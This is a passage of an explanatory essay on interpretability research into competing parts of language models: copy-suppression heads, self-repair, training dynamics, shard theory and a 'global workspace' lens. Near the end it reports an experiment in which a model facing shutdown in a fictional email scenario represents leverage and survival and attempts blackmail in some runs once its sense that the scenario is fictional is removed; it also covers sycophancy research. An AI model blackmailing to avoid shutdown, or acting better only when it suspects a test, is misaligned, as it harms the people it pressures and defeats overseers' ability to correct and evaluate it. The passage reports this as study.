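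The study used the logit lens to find out where this happens. The logit lens converts the residual stream into logits after each layer, as if the network ended there. In GPT-2, both words started with logits below 1 and ended at around 15, and the false word began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Both scores kept rising, so copying did not win by lowering the true word's score.

The researchers then calculated how much each component favored copying:

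margin = logit added to the false word − logit added to the true word.

The attention layers had larger margins than the MLPs, and the early layers contributed almost nothing. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed strongly toward the false word. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), accounted for about 70% of the push in the other direction.

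These two heads helped "Apple" gain on "Google" by suppressing "Google", without directly supporting "Apple". Like the copying heads, they took most of their information from the word "Google", but they lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head. They contributed less to the logit of the true word, "Apple", than the average head in their layers did.

Ortu and colleagues next quintupled the attention weight that each of these two GPT-2 heads gave to the false word. This raised the share of prompts in which the true word won from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. Removing both GPT-2 heads cut GPT-2's share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

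This is good causal evidence that the heads matter for these prompts. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the intervention could put the model in states it never encountered in training. A head's attention weights normally sum to one, but the intervention left the other weights unchanged, so the new total could be well above one.

### Two re-examinations

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in both models after fixing a problem with the data. Without the false sentence, the true word was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. With properly filtered prompts, boosting the two heads raised the true word's share from 5% to 46%.

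The result carried over poorly to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favored copying, but the opposition was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head or boosting the two heads that most favored the fact raised the true word's share only from 15% to 22%. Llama may divide this work among more heads than the older models do. The logit lens may also be missing something, because about half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer.

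The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When the second sentence was a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 gave the true word about half the time without any intervention. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), rewording the first sentence as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" also raised the true word's share, from 4% to 22%. Much of the original contest therefore seems to depend on the model completing a sentence it has just seen, rather than weighing a claim against what it learned in training.

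The question prompts also show what GPT-2 produced in place of the lost copies. Dotsinski and colleagues selected 4,329 prompts that GPT-2 answered with one of the two words, then boosted the heads.

| GPT-2 on question prompts | True word | False word | Another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Heads boosted | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

After the intervention, the model gave the false word on 1,996 fewer prompts, but it gave the true word on only 593 more. It gave some other word on the remaining 1,403. Among prompts where it still gave one of the two words, the true word's share is 94%, which makes the intervention look like a much better aid to recall than it was.

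### Falsehood or repetition

The original results could mean that the heads suppress words that conflict with what the model has learned, or that they suppress any word the model is about to copy. Campregher and colleagues tested this with a prompt whose first sentence was true: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Here the heads should make the model less likely to answer "Apple" only if they suppress copying in general.

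Boosting the heads did reduce the number of true answers. When the researchers multiplied the attention weights by ten, both models gave the true word less than 70% of the time. Pythia's other answers were mostly words such as "the" or "also". The heads that had made true answers more likely in the original experiment now made them less likely, which is strong evidence for the copying explanation.

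Campregher and colleagues also noticed that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the right answer in the subject's name. Dotsinski and colleagues give "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" as examples. With the attention weights multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true word in 71% of the prompts with such a hint and 23% of those without. More than four-fifths of its true answers therefore came from prompts with hints. Without a hint, it gave neither word 45% of the time. Pythia relied less on hints, and boosting its heads raised the true word's share from about 30% to about 40% even in prompts without them.

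Some heads don't consistently favor either the true or the false word. In Pythia, head L24H5 favored the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when the answer was a language. Its average margin over all prompts was 0.03, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have dismissed it.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained L10H7 by studying what the head does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love" at the output, which makes "war" more likely.

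The head's weights show both halves of this process. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a word draws the head's attention to that word more than to any other. For 84.7%, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues removed all of the head's effects except lowering the logits of words that were both predicted and already in the text. This preserved 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

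That account of one component is unusually complete, and it doesn't depend on whether a statement is false. In the iPhone prompts, "Google" has appeared before and earlier layers predict it, which is enough to trigger the head. The same group found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

Copy suppression generally makes GPT-2 a better predictor. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know why such heads develop. They may correct early parts of the model that copy too readily, or they may limit extreme confidence, which increases the loss when a prediction is wrong. Either way, the copying and suppressing heads would push a word's logit in opposite directions while both improving the same training objective, so opposition between two parts is poor evidence that training gave them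 different goals.

### Self-repair

Suppression also complicates removal experiments. Suppose a copying head adds 1 to the logit of "John", and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If researchers remove the copying head, the later head has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the difference as

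self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed part's direct contribution.

Here that gives −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. The later head appears to have compensated for the loss, but it has only stopped subtracting.

McDougall and colleagues looked for this effect in the task about Mary and John, where removing the three name-mover heads did surprisingly little damage. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the compensation for that removal. Backup heads also contributed, but in a different way. They attend less to a name while the name-movers are copying it, so they copy it more strongly once the name-movers are removed.

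Compensation also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer and found that another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely next word.

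Rushing and Nanda then removed individual heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied a lot from word to word. On some words the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without it.

Some of the repair comes from normalization. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalization then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure a rough guide. They first assumed that the repair was purposeful, but came to think that many cases might be side effects of putting a model in states that don't occur in normal use.

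L11H10 also compensates for L10H7. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, L11H10 has less to suppress, so L11H10 does more when L10H7 is missing. Removing only one of them would understate their combined effect. Ortu and colleagues removed both, which avoids this problem but doesn't show how other parts of the model responded. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, which disturbs normalization most, and suggest holding the normalization fixed. They also say self-repair may do little harm when the aim is only to find which parts matter, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest.

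### Opposition in an intact network

Parts of a model also oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what different layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, neighboring layers averaged about −0.2. Two random lists as long as Llama 3.1 8B's would almost always score within 0.05 of zero. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

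A negative similarity could arise because both layers respond to the same earlier input. To test this, the team scaled one layer's contribution up and down before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that contribution, which suggests that it responds to what the previous layer has added. In some directions the next layer cancelled nearly everything the previous layer had added, while in others it added about half as much again.

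Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this idea directly. In the models whose training they could follow, the opposition was absent early on and developed while the models were still learning to predict text, before any training on human preferences. The opposition was absent from GPT-2, so it can't be the general form of what L10H7 does. If it occurs several times for nearly every word, as they report for Llama, it is hard to see as a clash between goals.

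### A default refusal

One part of a model can also suppress another part's activity instead of an option's score. According to a summary in the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) identified such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's default response to a question amounts to saying that it can't answer. When the question contains a name the model recognizes, "known entity" features (patterns of activity associated with familiar people and things) inhibit that default, and the model answers.

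This may explain some hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, recognition could still switch off the refusal. The model would then produce an answer with no basis.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. found related features in Gemma 2 2B. By changing the activity of these features, they could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They found the features in the model before chat training, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando et al. conclude that chat training probably reused an existing mechanism.

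A model can recognize a name without having correct information about it. The forum post reports that Gemma, when asked in Arabic, confidently answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, and that steering the recognition features still worked on this wrong answer.

A default refusal that the recognition features can inhibit is enough to explain these results. The refusal need not favor any outcome, such as the user having accurate beliefs, or counteract the inhibition. Still, refusing to answer when one doesn't know looks more like a value than avoiding a repeated word does, since people might call it honesty or caution.

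### Predictions and values

Two parts make conflicting predictions if they support different answers about what is true or what text comes next. They have conflicting values if they would favor different actions even if they agreed on the facts and on what each action would lead to. For example, the baby's juice shard and social shard could share a correct picture of the room and still favor different plans. More information can resolve conflicting predictions but may not resolve conflicting values.

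"Apple" and "Google" are competing predictions of the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text, and if a document has just included the claim that Google developed the iPhone, that claim may well appear again. "Google" is therefore a sensible guess even if the model has learned that Apple developed the iPhone.

Sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of sound judgment, is a more promising place to look for a conflict between values. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies cases where a model changes a correct, checkable answer to match a user's false opinion. A natural explanation is that training on human approval taught the model to please users, and that pleasing them now competes with being accurate. Another possibility is that the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight.

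The two explanations can predict the same answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the user says that B is right. If the model treats this remark as 20 times more likely when B is right than when A is, the odds shift from 9:1 in favor of A to 20:9 in favor of B, and the probability of B rises to 69%. This adds about 3 to B's logit. A part of the model that favored agreement could add the same 3 even if the model gave the user's opinion no weight as evidence.

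*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tries to separate the explanations by adding a claim from an apparently reliable source that contradicts the user. The models sided with the source more often than with the user. This favors the evidence explanation, since a tendency only to please the user would give a model little reason to switch. The source may still have outweighed a smaller push toward agreement, and the paper acknowledges that accommodating the user may be part of the story. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work that used a Bayesian framework, a standard account of how evidence should change beliefs, to argue that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Models could still be treating the user's view as evidence but weighing it badly.

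Evidence from inside the networks doesn't yet show which explanation is right. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated opinion shifts the model's preferred answer in the late layers but did not establish how, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. A late shift is compatible with either explanation, as the late contest between "Apple" and "Google" illustrates. Knowing when sycophancy first appears in training would help. If it were already strong before any training on human preferences, a learned desire for approval would be a less likely cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* notes that earlier studies had not measured this systematically in a real production training process.

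The test that Campregher and colleagues used on the copying heads could be adapted to sycophancy. Researchers could boost a part of the model that they suspect favors accuracy, both when the user is wrong and when the user is right. If it does favor accuracy, boosting it should push the model away from the user's answer in the first case and toward it in the second, whichever words the answers use. Boosting a part that favors agreement should push the model toward the user's answer in both cases. A part that passed this test might still only track who is likely to be right. To show that it carries a value, researchers would also have to keep the evidence about the answer fixed, change only the answer's consequences (such as whether it pleases the user), and find that the part's effect changes too.

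## Competition during training

Parts can compete during training over the signal that determines which of them grow. This competition is strongest between parts that favor the same correct output, because each makes the other less necessary. By contrast, the heads that copy "Google" and the heads that suppress it oppose each other over a single output, and the juice-shard and the social shard compete over an action because they favor different plans.

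A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training uses it to adjust the weights to lower the loss. Once one part of the network produces the right output with high confidence, little loss remains, so other parts that could produce the same output receive only a small gradient.

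*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a case of this, in which a network learns rare features more slowly because common ones already give the right answer. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained to separate two groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal direction. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer didn't get it to use the vertical direction too.

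### A fast part and a slow part

Suppose parts A and B can both raise the correct answer's logit above that of a single wrong answer. If *p* is the probability of the correct answer, the usual loss is −log *p*, and its gradient pushes each part's contribution up in proportion to 1 − *p*. Both contributions start at zero, and A learns four times as fast as B, so each step adds 4 × (1 − *p*) to A's contribution and 1 − *p* to B's.

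| Step | Signal with A present | B's contribution with A present | Signal with B alone | B's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 2.26 |

After ten steps, A contributes 3.27 and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 98%. If A were then removed, B alone would give that answer only 69%, compared with 91% if B had trained alone. A never lowers B's activity or responds to it. The two parts affect each other's learning only through the error they share.

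Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism directly in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*. Many recent language models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The researchers trained small networks with two layers of each kind to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 blanks. To measure how much a layer contributed, they replaced its output with the output it gave for a different digit and recorded how much the correct digit's lead fell.

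The recurrent layers normally took over the copying. When Shen and colleagues froze those layers' weights partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply, and their gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in an undisturbed run. A gradual increase makes sense because freezing doesn't change the error immediately but slows its later decline.

The researchers also unfroze the recurrent layers 50 steps later. If the freeze had begun before about step 125, the attention layers extended their lead. If it had begun later, the recurrent layers overtook them again. An early lead can therefore determine which part does a job that either could do. Shen and colleagues used this effect to improve language models with up to a billion weights by freezing the recurrent layers at the start of training.

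### Memorizing and general circuits

In the example, B grows slowly but never shrinks. A part loses what it has learned only if something other than a weak signal reduces its weights.

One example is grokking, in which a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, and gets the new ones right only after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits. One memorizes the training examples and develops quickly, while the other applies a general rule and develops slowly. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces the same logits with smaller weights.

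Efficiency matters because of weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs 2 units of weight size per logit and the general circuit needs 1. To give the correct answer a lead of 4 logits on its own, the memorizing circuit needs a size of 8 and the general circuit needs a size of 4. If the penalty is half the square of the size, it is 32 for the memorizing circuit and 8 for the general one. Training can therefore lower the total loss by relying more on the general circuit, even when every training answer is already right.

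The lowest penalty in this example, 6.4, comes from a mixture of 3.2 logits from the general circuit and 0.8 from the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues found that, in their simplified model, the less efficient circuit can either keep a small share or disappear, depending on how quickly weights have to grow to produce larger outputs.

They tested their explanation on small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Memorizing more examples should take larger weights, while a general rule should need the same weights however many examples there are. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than the general rule when there are few enough examples. They confirmed both predictions about the weights by comparing networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, with networks that relied almost entirely on the general rule.

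This led them to the surprising prediction that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a small subset of the same examples. They confirmed this, and with a small enough subset, the network's accuracy on new examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, however strong the weight decay was. In another experiment, they chose dataset sizes at which the two circuits might be about equally efficient, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy. They predicted these effects before observing them, which is good evidence for the theory, but the theory is incomplete because grokking can also occur without weight decay.

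The training procedure also affects how many neurons stay in use. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a neuron stops contributing when its credit is small compared with the parts of its update that don't come from the gradient, such as weight decay. On the same kind of addition task, learning rules that rebalanced each neuron kept more neurons in use without changing the algorithm the network learned. The fact that a neuron stopped contributing is therefore weak evidence that it was bad at the task.

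### Rivals that share components

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two strategies that compete but share components. They trained transformers with two attention layers on images of handwritten characters. Each example showed two images with their labels, followed by a third image to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept its label throughout training.

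A network can solve this by finding the matching image and copying its label, which is in-context learning. It can also store in its weights which label belongs to the third image and look for that label among the two shown, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. To tell the strategies apart, they swapped the two labels in test examples. A network that copies from the matching image then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on its weights gives the label from training.

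The network relied mainly on in-context learning early in training and on the memory-based strategy later. Both were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training examples. During the change, heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the second layer barely changed. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before, except for versions from very early in training.

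The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning, the losing strategy, appeared at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had ended up using the memory-based strategy. Even second layers from networks for which in-context learning had never been useful helped, if they were taken from the middle of training. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, though, in-context learning no longer appeared.

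Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model, which in simplified form is

loss = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α × overlap.

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors of in-context learning and the memory-based strategy. Both errors depend on some shared parameters, which represent the second layer. The overlap term penalizes having both strategies' separate components at once, and α sets its size.

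The product creates competition for the training signal. The gradient that improves the memory-based strategy is multiplied by *E*₁ + μ, so it weakens as in-context learning improves. If μ is 0.1, as in the simulation, some signal remains when *E*₁ reaches zero, and the slower memory-based strategy can still develop. As *E*₂ then approaches zero, in-context learning loses its signal and the overlap penalty removes it. If μ is zero, in-context learning develops first and remains permanently.

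This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as good as its rival in the long run. When the researchers made copying easier by making the matching image identical to the third image, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in larger, 12-layer transformers. "Cooperation" here means only that the same weights are useful for both strategies.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compares four algorithms a transformer could use to predict sequences in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of random processes, and the researchers varied the size of the set from 4 to 2,048. A transformer could recognize a process from training or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence alone. Either way, it could count single states or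 pairs of neighboring states, which gives the four algorithms.

Park and colleagues then found the weighted average, or linear pool, of the four algorithms' predictions that best matched the network's. It fit almost perfectly. With 64 training processes, the network first relied on counts of single states in the current sequence, then on counts of pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted to recognizing the training processes, which worked better on those processes but worse on new ones. Weights fitted only to the training processes also predicted how the network's performance on new ones would rise and fall.

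A good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the network contains four separate circuits, since a single changing mechanism could produce the same averages. There is some evidence from inside the network, however, because the researchers could reconstruct the training processes from its neurons after it had returned to recognizing them, but not while it relied on counts of pairs.

### Active shards and later reinforcement

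Shard theory claims that the shards active now influence which shards training strengthens next. In a September 2022 essay, Turner uses the term "value drift" for reinforcement substantially changing the balance between the shards that influence everyday decisions. In his main example, an atheist starts dating a religious man. Her shards that favor her boyfriend's happiness and approval support going to church with him. She enjoys it, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led her there, so she gradually develops a religion-shard and converts.

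Active shards influence what a person does, and therefore which rewards she gets, as well as what she is thinking when a reward arrives. Turner argues that if a captor stimulated someone's reward circuitry while they fully convinced themselves they were saving a puppy, they would become more altruistic, not more attached to the stimulation. In another of his examples, approval-shards hide the purpose of going to church from shards that would oppose it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all shards use the same world model.

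The experiments on grokking and in-context learning test only part of Turner's argument, because the networks' outputs didn't affect which examples they saw next. They do count against the stronger claim that whatever dominates now will entrench itself, since memorizing and in-context learning both dominated for a time before other strategies replaced them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behavior affects the data it later trains on. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found in *Ray Interference* that this can effectively limit an agent to learning one thing at a time, even when learning several in parallel would be better.

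Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) observed a similar narrowing in language models. They trained models from scratch on math solutions in several formats, including two styles of code and prose, then rewarded them for correct answers to school math problems. In one model with 150 million weights, a single code format came to dominate the answers during the first pass through the problems.

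Turner's argument might suggest that the most common format would win, since a model can only be rewarded for answers it gives. But the simplest form of reinforcement learning pushes a format's logit by

share of answers × (its accuracy − average accuracy).

Suppose one format makes up 70% of answers and is right 30% of the time, while another makes up 30% and is right 50% of the time. Average accuracy is then 36%, and training gives the common format a push of −0.042 and the rare one a push of +0.042. If the rare format made up only 3% of answers, its push would be about seven times weaker because the model would try it less often, but training would still favor it over the more common, less accurate format.

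In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the format with the highest initial accuracy won. In one model, this was the less common format, which started with 28% of answers against its rival's 62%. They then trained another model with twice as much material in the rival format. The initial shares were similar and the less common format was again more accurate at first, but the rival won and overall accuracy fell. Neither initial frequency nor initial accuracy explains both results, perhaps partly because accuracy within a format changes during training, which the formula ignores.

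These results support Turner's claim that existing tendencies shape later reinforcement, but not the idea that they can simply reinforce themselves. Answer formats are also habits rather than values, and the experiment did not require a model to predict how a format would affect its future training.

A network can also be designed so that a module's learning depends on its current activity. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), each layer selects one module for an input and sets the outputs of the others to zero. The gradient from the classification task then updates only the selected module. A separate training signal can still change which module the layer selects next time.

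In shard theory, *broad picture of human values 1* claims that a shard will die out if others suppress it too often. But a lack of reinforcement alone would only stop the shard from growing, as with part B. For it to shrink, there would also have to be weight decay or new learning that overwrites the same weights.

peligrietzer, in *peligrietzer's shortform*, argues that a new shard can remain powerless if strong existing shards oppose what it leads to. Someone who takes ketamine before studying math might find it rewarding, but also learn of implications that other shards oppose. A single reward would then be too weak to change their behavior. This is plausible if reinforcement is gradual, but the experiments above don't test it, because none of the competing parts had to oppose another based on predicted consequences.

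### Prices and gradients

Describing training as competition also suggests a comparison with markets. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* lists John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, among several people who have noticed similarities between markets and machine learning. Wentworth's argument concerns backpropagation, which calculates gradients by working backward from a network's output.

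Suppose a mill turns wheat into flour and a bakery turns flour into bread that sells for $4 a loaf. If another kilogram of flour would produce 1.5 more loaves, it is worth $6 to the bakery. In a competitive market, the bakery keeps buying flour until another kilogram brings in no more than it costs, so at equilibrium flour costs $6. If another kilogram of wheat would produce 0.75 kilograms of flour, wheat costs $4.50. For each input,

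price of input = price of output × extra output per extra unit of input.

Backpropagation follows the same rule. It multiplies the gradient at a component's output by how much that output changes with the component's input, then passes the result back to the preceding component. Wentworth concludes that equilibrium prices play the role of gradients. This requires each firm to be too small to affect prices, and the market to have reached equilibrium.

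The analogy between circuits and firms holds for the calculation but not for what the parts do. Unlike a bakery, which owns its flour, pays for it and can go bankrupt, a circuit owns and spends nothing. Two bakeries can't use the same flour, but any number of circuits can use the same feature, and backpropagation adds up the gradients from all of them. Firms also adjust their purchases to increase their own profits, while the training procedure adjusts every circuit's weights to reduce one overall loss. Even when engineers use Nash's bargaining formula to combine gradients from several tasks, the training procedure does the calculation without any offers from the circuits.

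Some reinforcement learning systems use auctions to sell one agent at a time the right to act. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* mentions several, including Eric Baum's Hayek Machine and Caspar Oesterheld's BRIA. Their algorithms include bids and payments, which ordinary gradient descent does not have.

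## Bargaining: what it requires and whether parts of a network can do it

Suppose two housemates have to divide 10 hours of driving in a shared car. If they can't agree, neither gets the car and both take the bus, which each considers as good as 2 hours of driving. Agreeing therefore gains them 6 hours in total, and if they split this gain equally, each drives for 5 hours. Now suppose a friend offers one housemate lifts that are as good to her as 6 hours of driving. Agreeing now gains them only 2 hours in total, and splitting this gain equally gives her 7 hours and her housemate 3.

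She gets more of the car only because her disagreement point, which is what she gets if they reach no agreement, has changed. Neither of them values driving any more or less than before, so a rule that just added up how much each of them wants the car would give the same answer in both cases.

Bargaining in this strict sense requires parties that have preferences over outcomes. Each party must represent the other and what both would get without a deal. It must be able to make its conduct depend on the other's, as in "I'll do this if you do that". It also needs some reason to expect the other to keep the deal, such as a contract or the prospect of future dealings.

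### Thermostats, heads, circuits and personas

If a heater set to 21 degrees and an equally strong cooler set to 19 run in the same room, and each works harder the further the room is from its setting, the room settles at 20 degrees. If the heater is twice as strong, the room settles at about 20.3. These results resemble compromises weighted by power. But if the devices are equally strong and the room would stay at 20 degrees without them, switching both off would give the same temperature without using any energy. Neither device can propose this, because each senses only the temperature.

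| | Preferences over outcomes | Represents the other party and the no-deal result | Conduct depends on the other's | Can rely on a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thermostats | A set temperature only | No | Only through the room | No |
| Attention head | No sign of any | No sign of it | Yes, through its input | No |
| Large circuit | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Yes, for a limited number of steps | Unclear |
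| Persona | Expressed in words and choices | Yes | Yes, in written text | Weakly |

The two heads that suppress copying in GPT-2 respond to each other, but only in the way that a cooler does less when a heater is off. Neither head is known to pursue an outcome by different means in different circumstances, which would be some evidence of a preference. Neither head's response depends on what would happen if the two failed to agree.

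A large circuit might come closer to bargaining, because it could evaluate outcomes and contain a model of another circuit, much as a language model contains information about people. The circuits for factual recall, copying and addition in the previous sections show no sign of either ability, but researchers chose those tasks because they are simple.

A persona is a character that a language model can write and act as, such as the helpful assistant that most chat models present to users. Of the four candidates, it comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it can express preferences, describe its opponent's position and make conditional offers. It is much less clear whether two personas in one model could rely on each other, since the same weights produce both and the next token can always break a promise either has made.

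### A shared workspace in one forward pass

Within a single forward pass, a part in layer 5 finishes its work on a token before a part in layer 20 begins, so it can't receive a reply. Two circuits that each span many layers could still exchange several messages, and a common format that both could read and write would help.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reported something like this format in Anthropic's Claude models. The paper drew on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialized processes work separately in the brain, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all read.

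Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated

*J* = average change in the final state per small change in this layer's state,

where the average covers the current and later tokens of 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's state by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the state disposes the model to say, now or later. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although this word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

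Many computations can use the same entry. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. The researchers also identified attention heads that relay these entries between tokens. When they removed the top 1% of these heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in it fell from 54% to 9%. Removing the same number of random heads did not lower it.

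This is good evidence for a channel through which parts of a network exchange information. The channel is also narrow. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

The workspace also shows some competition. When the researchers blended the input for two country names in varying proportions, early layers tracked the proportions smoothly, but from about a third of the way through the network, the state switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles winner-take-all competition, though between two readings of a word rather than two values.

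Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, compared these results with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the finding a landmark but consider competitive, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace not yet fully demonstrated, even if the blending experiment points that way. They also note that the model largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain a thought in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a network can imitate such loops for as many steps as it has layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. If an offer and a reply each took as many layers as that multiplication, one forward pass would have room for just a few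 rounds.

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reproduced the core results in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he describes the workspace as a working memory for intermediate results and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. On this reading, the workspace doesn't require several parties, because even a single calculation needs somewhere to store an intermediate result such as the number 21.

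To bargain, parts of a network would need not only shared access to concepts but also a way to tell which part is offering what, and on which condition. The lens shows an unstructured collection of words, so a list containing "cheese", "corner" and "agree" would not show whether one part had made an offer to another. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace, and they found no evidence that the rest of the network consists of separate modules that could act as parties.

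The lens might also miss an offer. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens's averaging favors directions whose effects persist through the layers, stay steady from token to token and are consistent across contexts. They leave open whether such directions form a global workspace. The effect of an offer should vary a lot with context, since it depends on who makes it and what each side would get without a deal. Failing to find offers with this lens would therefore be weak evidence that there are none.

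The clearest signs of bargaining in the workspace concern a deal with someone outside the network. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions associated with the scenario being artificial.

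Here the model apparently represents the executive as another party, what will happen without a deal, and something to threaten him with. But the bargaining is between the executive and the assistant persona, not between two parts of Claude. Comparing the model before and after its training as an assistant suggests that this training gives the workspace a particular point of view, which it previously lacked. When told not to think about something while copying a sentence, the trained assistant showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the earlier version. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the assistant monitoring its own thoughts. Even if they are right, this is evidence for one character with its own reactions, rather than several that negotiate.

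### Voices in a written chain of reasoning

A model that reasons in writing has far more room for an exchange, because it can write an offer, read it back and reply, even thousands of tokens later. The written steps can also serve some of the same functions as the workspace. Suppressing the workspace damaged Sonnet 4.5's answers to school math problems much less when the model wrote out its working.

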